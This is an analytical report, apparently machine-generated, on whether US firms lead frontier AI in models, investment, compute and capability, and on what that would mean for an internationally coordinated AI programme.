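# Would US firms dominate frontier AI, and what would that mean for a globally coordinated programme?

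## What do "US dominance" and "a globally coordinated programme" mean?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, along with the work of building its successors. A handful of companies and research laboratories do that work, according to *Leading AI companies* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Proposals to coordinate advanced AI worldwide often assume that most of these developers are American, that they would join an arrangement led by the US government before any other, and that the rest of the world would follow. This report examines whether US firms would dominate the frontier and, if they did, how much other countries would still get to decide.

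It matters who the developers are because a government can only compel people and companies within its legal reach. If the frontier consists of a few firms under one government, that government could do a lot before anyone drafts a treaty, whereas a worldwide arrangement covering a hundred firms in forty countries would more or less have to start as one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that training the largest models takes so much money and so many advanced chips that international governance can concentrate on five to ten companies. This depends on the frontier staying expensive, and Belfield concedes that the case weakens a good deal if better algorithms, or ways of spreading training across many sites, let smaller groups compete.

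Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, or the stock of chips that supplies it. Chips differ in processing power, so analysts usually count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), for instance, counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100.

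An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download and run. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) separates weights licensed without restrictions from those whose licences set conditions or exclude commercial use. With a closed model, the developer keeps the parameters and customers send requests to its servers, so a government can order the developer to change or withdraw the service. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it.

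AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do, but definitions vary widely. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds that the system must do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2020) requires only that a system can reason across a wide range of domains, and it counts one-person hobby projects that aim at this. A claim about who leads in "AGI projects" can therefore mean very little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

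"Frontier" has a milder version of the same problem. Belfield reserves the word for models that use more training compute than any before them and that may threaten national security. Epoch AI also counts developers with fewer chips if their models compete globally, citing the leading Chinese laboratories as the example. Under Belfield's definition, a Chinese firm that nearly matched the leaders on a smaller budget would not count, so the frontier would look more American than it would if we compared models by capability.

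### What "American" can mean

A company can be American by its place of incorporation, its ownership, the location of its laboratory or data centres, or the nationality of its staff and investors. These criteria usually give the same result, but they conflict for Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind Google's Gemini models.

DeepMind is British by incorporation but American by ownership. According to Companies House's *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, an entry in the British company register, the firm's controlling shareholder is DeepMind Holdings Limited, which is also a company under the law of England and Wales. One step further up the ownership chain is Alphabet, the American parent of Google, which bought DeepMind in 2014. BlueDot Impact's *State of AI in different countries* therefore lists DeepMind with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI as "U.S. companies or subsidiaries of U.S. companies".

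The laboratory's location gives a less stable answer. Fitzgerald and colleagues assign each project to the country where its administrative or operational leadership sits, and in 2020 they described DeepMind as a Google project based in London. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, reported that in August 2026 Google moved control of its AI work from London to California under Koray Kavukcuoglu. According to insider.gr's *Google*, a Greek account of reporting by the Financial Times, Kavukcuoglu had already left London for Google's headquarters the year before, and now runs the development of Gemini and reports directly to Google's chief executive. Demis Hassabis, until then DeepMind's chief executive, became chief scientist of Alphabet. The London laboratory remains open, and Google's *We’re expanding our London home in King's Cross* announces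 the purchase of another building there and calls the campus "a key AI development hub". Under the leadership rule, DeepMind's most important work has arguably moved from the UK to the US, even though its owner is the same and much of its staff is still in London.

"American compute" can mean chips on US soil, chips that US companies own, or chips that US laboratories use, and these are different quantities. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that the hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that own most AI chips, often build data centres abroad. Google, for example, has one at Waltham Cross, just north of London. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that its country rankings don't show who uses the machines, since customers can reach them from anywhere through the cloud. The owner may not be the user either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent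 most of their compute, and Google rents out or uses elsewhere a large portion of its own, which DeepMind therefore cannot use.

The loosest of the five senses concerns a firm's staff and investors. The encyclopaedia article *Google DeepMind* lists research centres in the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Switzerland as well as the firm's London base, and frontier laboratories everywhere hire from abroad. A foreign government might discourage its citizens from working for a US firm, and a foreign fund with a minority stake might have a say in some decisions, but neither would normally be able to choose what the firm trains.

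*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains why physical location alone doesn't settle which country has authority over an AI company. International law recognises a territorial principle, under which a state may claim authority over conduct on its soil, and a nationality principle, under which it may claim authority over its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Both the United States and China have used the nationality principle to make their companies hand over data on request, wherever the servers are. In DeepMind's case, Britain has a claim over the London laboratory, the data centre and the British-registered company, while the United States has a claim over Alphabet, which can instruct its subsidiary. Richardson and colleagues stress that whether a claim leads to control depends on the government's power to enforce it, the company's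 cooperation and existing agreements between states.

Here, a US firm is a company headquartered in the United States or controlled by a US parent, wherever its laboratories and data centres are, so DeepMind counts. This is the most useful test for asking who would join a coordinated programme, because the parent company decides what to train, where to build and whether to sign up. The definition leaves out the influence a host country has over a local laboratory, but British ministers do not seem to think that influence is very strong. *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London* (Shehadi, 2026) describes a government that courts Anthropic and OpenAI while promising to back domestic firms and reduce its "over-dependencies" on foreign ones. In the same month, OpenAI cited energy costs and uncertainty over copyright law when it shelved a planned British data centre, a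 decision Britain could influence but not make.

Published counts of models by country do not all use this test. Stanford HAI assigns a model to every country where at least one of its authors has an institution, so one model can count twice, but its separate ranking of organisations lists DeepMind's work under Google. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) uses the location of the authors' primary organisation. A Gemini model with authors in London and California could therefore count as partly British in one chart and as Google's in another.

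### Three kinds of programme

A globally coordinated programme is an arrangement among many countries to build advanced AI jointly, set common rules for it, or limit the pace of its development. People tend to use the same terms ("international cooperation", "a CERN for AI") for all three, though firms would have to do quite different things under each. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) draws part of this distinction by separating bodies that would develop frontier AI and share access to it from bodies that would set standards, monitor compliance and control inputs.

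In a joint development project, several governments own and oversee one effort to build advanced AI. Such a project needs the firms' staff and models, and in practice their chips too. Forethought's version would contract the work out to one or more existing companies. Belfield also expects a partnership, because buying the companies could cost trillions of dollars, expropriating them would meet fierce legal and political resistance, and a government would want willing partners. This seems right, since a government could seize the chips but would struggle to keep the engineers from resigning.

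Common rules require firms to comply but otherwise leave them intact. Belfield writes that firms might have to notify the government before a very large training run, disclose how they protect their models against theft, report big data centres, and share safety test results. National regulators would enforce these duties, and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would align the national regimes and check on them. Such rules do some good even if their coverage has gaps, because a firm that tests its models carefully is safer than one that does not, whatever a competitor in another country is doing. But the firm will complain, with some justice, that it bears costs the competitor escapes.

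An agreed limit on pace is much less forgiving because it needs nearly all frontier developers to comply. Anyone who carries on gains ground every month that the others hold back. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem in which every project would be better off if all of them kept high safety standards, but each can improve its own chances of finishing first by cutting corners. A limit could start small, though. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal in which the United States, once AI had crossed certain capability thresholds, would pause frontier development for one month and call other nations together to draft treaties. A single country could probably do that without losing its lead if it were well over a month ahead, but a two-year pause would require a far larger lead.

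Real proposals mix these types. Members of Forethought's joint project would also ban frontier training outside it, while Belfield proposes selling the newest chips first, or eventually only, to the joint project, which would avoid an outright ban. Either way, a project meant to be the only one of its kind faces the same problem as a limit on pace, because it must deal with every serious developer that stays out.

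How much US dominance is "enough" depends on what the programme is trying to do. A joint project could start with one or two of the best laboratories, even if the US share of all developers were modest. For common rules, a larger US share means that the rules cover more of the frontier from the start. For a limit on pace, the share can be badly misleading, because even if nine firms out of ten comply, the result is poor if the tenth is close behind the leader and keeps going.

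### The argument in steps

The case for starting in Washington runs roughly as follows.

1. Most frontier developers are US firms.
2. US firms answer first to US law and US politics.
3. So a programme could begin as a US-led arrangement, meaning an agreement that the US government starts and shapes, and it would already cover most of the frontier.
4. Other countries would then decide whether to join, on terms that others had largely set.

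Fitzgerald and colleagues made a version of this argument in 2020. They argued that the concentration of projects in the United States and its allies could make it much easier to establish policy with jurisdiction over most of them, including all the larger ones. They also cite an earlier suggestion by Scherer that US regulation might be a prelude to an international treaty. A plan that relies on the United States without its allies is simpler, but it rests on a stronger assumption than theirs.

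Once we define "frontier" and "US", we can determine whether most frontier developers are US firms by counting them. The count can change within a year or two.

The claim that these firms answer first to the United States is partly empirical. A lawyer can look up which laws bind Alphabet or OpenAI and which agencies can enforce them. But the firms also sell in Europe and Asia, run laboratories and data centres there, and have to obey local law when they do. Saying that they answer "first" to the United States implies that the US government would prevail in a conflict, which is a political judgement, though probably a sound one in most cases.

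The idea of a US-led start is entirely a political judgement. It assumes that a US government would want such an arrangement, a premise missing from the list. Washington could start one because most of the developers are under its law, but an administration that regards the American lead as a prize might prefer to extend it and leave coordination to others.

The prediction about other countries is also a political judgement, and perhaps the weakest part of the argument, because it treats them as passive. Belfield points out that the supply chain for advanced chips runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which gives all four bargaining power. In Forethought's proposal, a group of other democracies forms a coalition before it makes a deal with the United States, so that Washington does not set the terms alone. A government that still disliked the terms could stay out and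 build on open-weight models, which no US-led arrangement could withdraw once their developers had released them.

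## What share of AI projects, models and companies is in the United States?

The United States has roughly 40% of the leading AI developers, a little over half of the notable models and more than 80% of the private investment. These figures measure different things, and only some are relevant to who could join a coordinated programme.

### The surveys of AGI projects

The earliest systematic counts covered projects that were trying to build AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 of them, with a presence in 30 countries. Most were in the United States, and nearly all the others were in countries allied with it. Six were in China, all of them small, though some belonged to organisations that could have expanded them quickly. According to its publisher, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the survey drew on earlier technical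 surveys, a specialist journal, conference proceedings, two online lists and web searches.

Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the 2017 survey in 2020 and found 72 active projects. They placed 32 of these in the United States, 5 in China and 4 in the UK, with three each in Australia, Canada, Russia and Switzerland. The total was 60% higher than the 45 projects counted in 2017, but most of the increase came from a wider search. Fitzgerald and colleagues had added searches of Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had asked readers of the first survey for suggestions. These new methods found 26 of the 72 projects, so the old ones would have found only 46. Applying the wider search to 2017 raised that year's total to 70. The number of US-based projects fell slightly between 2017 and 2020.

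They searched mainly in English and warn that they probably missed projects that work in other languages. This almost certainly makes the US share look too high. If they missed ten Chinese projects, for example, the true US share was 39%, not 44%. They also found six projects that had been active in 2017 but became visible only later, which is one reason they treat 72 as a lower bound. GitHub data similarly miss some Chinese projects, since many Chinese developers use domestic alternatives such as Gitee and GitCode, as Stanford HAI points out.

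A bigger problem today is that the survey mostly leaves out deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which is how every current frontier developer builds its models. Fitzgerald and colleagues included a deep-learning project only if it explicitly aimed at AGI, because there were too many others to examine individually. They acknowledged that the picture would be substantially different if deep learning could lead to AGI. They also checked large companies, including Alibaba and Amazon, and found no AGI project at either of those two. In 2025 Alibaba released 11 notable models, more than any developer except OpenAI and Google.

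The counts are out of date, but people still make the policy argument that came with them, that concentration in the United States and its allies makes policymaking easier. Baum had already made it in 2017, and Fitzgerald and colleagues connected it to the danger of a race. They cite a game-theoretic model by Armstrong and colleagues in which the risk of catastrophe rises with the number of competing projects, and also when each project strongly prefers its own AGI to anyone else's. Fitzgerald and colleagues hoped that concentration among friendly countries would help both formal policy and informal coordination, especially as many projects shared staff or parent organisations. The United States also had a part in six of the nine projects with a Chinese presence, which they took as a sign of cooperation more than competition.

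The share of projects in the United States and allied countries depends on who counts as an ally. If the allies are the NATO members of 2020 plus Japan and Australia, the combined total was 49 of the 72 projects, or about two thirds. Two of the four largest projects, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were in Lausanne, in neutral Switzerland, so the authors' claim that policy could cover all the larger projects assumes that Switzerland would cooperate. The authors concede that open-source code is a further difficulty. At least some of the code for 33 projects was freely available online, so anyone could have continued the work in a country outside the arrangement.

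### Counting notable models

Models are a better guide to the current frontier than developers' stated ambitions. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable AI models from 2025, of which 50 came from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the UK had one each. Companies working alone made 87 of the 95.

The list comes from Epoch AI, and "notable" is a fairly loose term. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the page that sets out its criteria, a model needs to pass only one of several tests:

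- more than 5,000 citations
- more than a million monthly users
- a training cost of at least $1 million, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date if that is higher
- the best performance at the time on some task of genuine interest
- comparable historical importance

Epoch AI's staff can also add a model at their discretion. A model can therefore qualify even if it cost a hundredth as much as the most expensive one, or because it is the best at a narrow task. Epoch AI gives the example of GraphCast, which forecasts the weather. The rule for "frontier" models is much stricter and admits only those that were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released.

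The selection of notable models may also favour American ones. In a study of Chinese computing trends, Epoch AI dropped the notability requirement because Chinese models had historically been less likely to meet it. The United States would probably have a smaller share of all models than of notable ones, although many of the additional models would matter little to anyone designing a treaty.

Stanford HAI assigns each model to the countries of its authors' institutions. If researchers at Stanford and at Tsinghua University in Beijing publish a model together, it adds one to both the American and Chinese counts but only one to the world total. The 50 American and 30 Chinese models may therefore be fewer than 80 different models, and one co-author at an American institution is enough for a model to count as American. Google released 12 notable models in 2025, but the UK's total was one, so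 DeepMind's London authors hardly affected the British count.

The totals also change after publication, sometimes by a lot. Fudan University's summary of the Index gives 61 American and 15 Chinese models for 2023, and 40 and 15 for 2024. The 2025 figures are 50 and 30, yet Stanford HAI reports that releases fell in every major area that year. For both to be true, the 2024 count must since have risen above 50 for the United States and above 30 for China, so late additions must have more than doubled the Chinese figure. Comparing the 2025 figures with the original 2024 ones would therefore wrongly suggest that Chinese output doubled in a year.

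The numbers for 2025 will presumably grow too. Stanford HAI copied the data on 12 February 2026, and Epoch AI says less prominent models can take months to enter the database. If ten more Chinese models and five more American ones are added, the US share will fall from 53% to 50%.

Epoch AI also tracks "large-scale" models, those trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. This fixed threshold leaves less room for judgement than the notability rules do. Over half of the known large-scale models are American and a quarter are Chinese, and the Chinese share has been growing. The European Union has 45 and the UK 42. The similar US share on both lists suggests that the "about half" figure does not depend on the notability rules. However, the lists are not independent, because Epoch AI collected both, and a developer that publishes nothing about its training is hard to place on the large-scale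 list.

### Companies and investment

The American lead looks much larger when measured by investment. Stanford HAI reports that 3,499 AI companies worldwide received new funding in 2025, including 1,953 in the United States, 172 in the UK and 161 in China. Private investment in US companies was $285.9 billion, 23 times the Chinese total of $12.4 billion. Anthropic raised $13 billion in a single funding round, slightly more than all the private investment recorded for China that year.

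The company count is a poor measure of frontier AI activity. Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2026) counts firms that have raised more than $1.5 million and whose descriptions or websites contain certain keywords, so a small firm that sells accounting software with an AI feature can qualify. Only 311 of the 3,499 companies work on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Very few of those train large models of their own, so an agreement on frontier AI could leave out nearly all the companies counted.

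Investment is a more informative measure, because frontier models are expensive to train. The US share is also higher in generative AI, the most relevant category. American companies received 96% of private investment in it ($163.6 billion of $170.9 billion). But these figures cover financing events such as venture capital rounds, so they exclude what companies like Google and Alibaba spend on AI from their own revenue.

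They also leave out Chinese state money, as Stanford HAI acknowledges. China's government guidance funds, which invest public money for a return while serving the state's priorities, put an estimated $912 billion into all industries between 2000 and 2023. About $184 billion of that went to AI companies, which is the relevant figure here. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary for general readers, mentions only the $912 billion, which could give the impression that China's AI spending rivals America's.

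Counting the guidance funds narrows the long-run gap between US and Chinese investment considerably. Since 2013, US companies have attracted $757 billion in private investment and Chinese companies $132 billion, a ratio of nearly six to one. Adding the funds' $184 billion to the Chinese total lowers the ratio to about 2.4 to one, although the periods don't match exactly and some of the money may be counted twice. The effect is probably much smaller for 2025 alone. The funds averaged under $8 billion a year over 24 years, and even if the current rate were three times that, US companies would still have received about eight times as much as Chinese ones.

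### One question, several answers

The table compares the main counts. The percentages are calculated from Fitzgerald and colleagues' figures for AGI projects and Stanford HAI's figures for everything else.

| What is counted | United States | Total | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations on the AI Index's list, 2025 | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| AGI projects, 2020 | 32 | 72 | 44% |
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 95 | 53% |
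| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 1,953 | 3,499 | 56% |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $344.7 billion | 83% |

The top row covers the 20 organisations that Stanford HAI charts by number of notable models. Eight are American: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Nvidia, the University of Illinois and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Eleven are in mainland China or Hong Kong, which puts China ahead by this count, and one, LG AI Research, is in South Korea. The US share is 40% with or without the universities and the nonprofit, since 6 of the remaining 15 organisations are American.

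The American share in the same chart is higher if we count models instead of organisations. The eight American organisations are 40% of those listed, but they have 52 of the 90 models, or 58%. (That is two more than the 50 in the country count, probably because a joint model counts once for each partner.) The difference is mostly because the American organisations average between six and seven models each, and the Chinese ones about three. The list seems to be incomplete, as it has no French or Canadian organisation even though each of those countries is credited with a model, and a longer list could easily shift the 40% by several points.

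The 44% for AGI projects is close to these figures more or less by coincidence. The survey assigns projects to countries by where their leadership sits, so it counts DeepMind among the four British projects. Counting DeepMind as American because Google owns it raises the US share only slightly, to 33 of 72, or 46%. The change has a much larger effect among the four projects that the survey classed as large, one of which was DeepMind. OpenAI was the only one of the four based in the United States, so the US share of large projects was 25%, or 50% with DeepMind.

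A count of projects gives each one the same weight, so AGI Laboratory, a small American company, counts as much as OpenAI. Thirty of the 72 projects were in the smallest size class, with about five full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. The largest projects had more than 100 times the staff of the smallest. If twenty hobbyists in Europe had announced AGI projects the following week, the US share would have dropped to 35%, though nobody's chance of building AGI would have changed noticeably.

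A count of notable models is less vulnerable to this, but it gives a specialised weather model the same weight as a company's most powerful general-purpose system. The American share of the most capable models is higher than in any of the model counts. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capability index has come from the United States.

The number of firms that would have to sign is probably a more useful figure for someone planning a US-led arrangement. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI together released 43 notable models in 2025, which is 45% of the world total. The US government could invite all four to one meeting, but it would not have the same influence over Alibaba, which released more notable models that year than Anthropic did.

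## How far ahead are US firms in computing power and capability, and will it last?

US firms are far ahead in compute and a few months ahead in capability. The compute lead is easier to measure, although its size depends on whether compute is counted by location, owner or user.

### Location, ownership and use

The United States has received about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These shares are based on customs records and domestic production data, so China's share includes chips it makes itself. They show which country the chips are in, but not who owns them.

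Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips by converting chip vendors' revenue into numbers of chips, then dividing the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, equivalent to around 5 million H100 chips, and that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned an estimated 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

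The 72% and 71% figures are close only by coincidence. The 72% covers chips located in the US, whoever owns them, while the 71% covers chips owned by five companies anywhere in the world. Total US ownership must be higher than 71%, because those five don't include xAI or cloud companies such as CoreWeave.

Any one laboratory uses a much smaller share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had disclosed that its data centres had a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, which converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but some had not yet been installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and OpenAI had 11% of them, whereas if it takes six months, 12 million were running and OpenAI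 had 14%.

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos and adverts or to run smaller developers' models. A government that wanted to control frontier AI through chips could reach most of them by regulating five hyperscalers, but its rules would also cover many chips used for other purposes, such as running Instagram. The laboratories' share may rise quite soon. OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute each year while the world's stock has tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started from 20% and kept up that pace, their share would double in two and a half years.

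### How much smuggling changes the picture

China's share of computing power is 10% by location but only 5% by ownership, probably mainly because Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its ownership figures. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. China had bought legally or made about 1.2 million more, which brings its total to about 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide. That is close to the 10% by location, though the match may be partly luck because the location and ownership figures cover different periods. Some smuggled chips seem to pass through Chinese customs. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

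Epoch AI reached 660,000 H100-equivalents by averaging two estimates. One starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists allege went missing, and scales this up to account for undetected cases. The largest known case is an indictment of employees of the US server maker Supermicro involving $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The other estimate multiplies the number of grey-market vendors inside China by the volume each one sells. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, and the 90% confidence interval for the combined figure runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI doesn't know whether investigators catch 10% of the trade or 80%.

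Smuggled chips may account for a third of China's compute, and more than half at the top of the range, but they matter much less to the comparison with the United States. Even with 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents, China would have had about 2.8 million in all, a little over half of what Google owned.

There are two other reasons to treat the Chinese figures as minimums. Chinese companies rent chips in foreign data centres, which US export controls generally allowed as of April 2026, and Epoch AI's ownership count assigns those chips to the companies that own them. The Federal Reserve (2026) also warns that data on Chinese computing clusters are lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little about its infrastructure. Neither problem seems nearly big enough to close a sevenfold gap.

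### Why a small score gap says little

Capability is harder to measure than computing power. Stanford HAI reports that the best US model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026 on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October.

The percentage is close to meaningless because Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two scores matters. If a model is ahead by *d* points, the chance that a voter prefers it is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). Leading models score roughly 1,500, so a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and voters would choose the US model about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would leave these predictions unchanged but reduce the percentage gap to 1.6%.

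A different problem with rankings is that they don't show how far apart models are. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. By September it was ninth, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *As the World Debates the Risks of AI*. It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models.

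A model can also rank high on a general index and still do far worse than the leaders on hard tasks. The newsletter Interconnects warns that an average over many tests can hide one where the difference is dramatic. In the same month that Kimi K3 came third, the British and American government AI institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). One of their tests used 41 real flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% and the leading US models 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The US models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get those results.

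Public tests probably also understate how far behind the followers are. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* compares them to take-home exams, on which it is fairly easy to cheat. A developer can also raise its score without cheating, by training on tasks that resemble the test. *How far behind are open models?* split 17 benchmarks into private and public ones and found that open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones but only 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones.

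The measured gap between US and Chinese models also depends on the choice of tests. In late November 2026, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported index scores of 65 for the leading US model and 47 for the leading Chinese one, a gap of 28%. Less than a week later, the engineer Sebastian Raschka put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 368 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337 on a different index, a gap of 8%, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his analysis. The two indices use different tests and units, so there is no reason to expect their percentages to agree.

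### Measuring the gap in months

A gap in time is easier to interpret. The usual method is to take an open-weight model, find when closed models first did equally well, and count the months between. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), does this for hacking skills, using 70 short tasks and some long simulated attacks on company networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* repeats the comparison for every day from January to late May 2026, and Raschka uses a fixed early version of the Artificial Analysis index so that old and new models remain comparable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five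 fields, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

| Estimate | Date (2026) | Field | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January–May | General | Open against closed | 4 months |
| CAISI, via The Decoder | May | Five fields | One Chinese model against US | 8 months |
| AISI | July | Cyber | Open against closed | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October | Cyber | Open against closed | 6–7 months |
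| Raschka, via HeadTopics | December | General | Open against closed | 3 months |

These estimates conflict less than they seem to, partly because they were made at different times. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it was released and 93 days behind on 3 December, 29 days later. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when the next good open-weight model comes out, so estimates made just after a release are smaller than those made just before.

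The rest is mostly due to differing definitions. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as level until the best closed model is *significantly* better, which favours the follower. Raschka starts counting when a closed model first passes the open-weight model's score, even if the margin is wide. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) use a tougher standard, measuring how long it takes for an open-weight model to beat a particular closed one. An open-weight model took 4.8 months to beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

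US firms seem to be roughly three to eight months ahead in capability, with a smaller lead on general benchmarks and a larger one on harder or more private tests. The trend is less clear. AISI found that the cyber gap, which was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, had narrowed, and Cloutier and colleagues found that the time open-weight models need to catch up has halved with each generation of AI. But CAISI thinks China is falling further behind, and the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant gap. The blogger thezvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the model was about six months behind, and noted that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's general index lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

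A lag of a few months can mean a noticeable gap in capability. Epoch AI earlier put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points on its index, the same as the gap between two successive OpenAI flagships, o3 and GPT-5. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measures the length of hacking task that a model can complete half the time. This length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open-weight models are 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The leading models can therefore handle hacking tasks about twice as long as open-weight models can.

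Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports two comparisons of open-weight and closed models by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. The best open-weight model was only three index points behind the closed leader, but 4.4 months behind in the length of tasks it could do. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can do tasks about 1.7 times as long. Mozilla also found that open-weight models were improving faster, with task length doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends held, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in roughly a year, but extrapolating two fitted curves that far is very uncertain, and Mozilla advocates for open models.

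Faster progress also means that the lag can shrink in months without the gap in capability shrinking. By Cloutier and colleagues' figures, open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up with the first reasoning model, when a new frontier model arrived every 120 days on average. They took 4.8 months to catch up with Claude Opus 4.5, when one arrived every 51 days. The lag therefore grew from about two releases to about three. Thezvi seems right that the months are "denser now", but this doesn't prove that the capability gap has grown, because newer releases may be smaller improvements.

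### Open against closed is a different comparison

Most of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, but readers often take them to compare China with the United States. The two comparisons overlap because the best open-weight models are currently Chinese and the best closed ones are American. But Amazon's Ergo is American and open-weight, and Raschka found that it was 175 days behind the closed frontier when it was released, nearly three times the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Until DeepSeek's rise at the end of 2024, the leading open-weight models were often Meta's.

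When the best open-weight model is Chinese, the gap between US and Chinese public models can't be larger than the open–closed gap, because China's best public model is at least as good as its best open-weight one, and a closed Chinese model might be better. This comparison leaves out unreleased models, and US firms hold some of theirs back. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's Mythos finished training about 114 days before the company released Fable, its publicly available counterpart. Chinese firms also test models before release, so we can't just add 114 days to the US lead, but comparing release dates probably understates it.

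The two gaps also matter to a coordinated programme for different reasons. The China–US gap is how long the strongest rival takes to reach a given capability. The open–closed gap is how long that capability takes to become available to anyone with enough hardware, including countries that have never trained a large model. Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3 lists 64 or more AI chips, which a government or large company could manage easily enough but a hobbyist could not. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server was about 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points below.

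### What could widen the lead

China's shortage of chips is the best reason to expect the American lead in compute to last. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese producer, will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, attributes the shortage to American and allied controls on chipmaking machines, which prevent Chinese manufacturers from producing at scale.

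China would also have to spend heavily just to keep its current share of the world's computing power. New computing capacity is doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the world's total stock grows at that rate and China adds nothing, China's share will fall from 10% to 4% within a year. US firms have most of the money to pay for such growth, as China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

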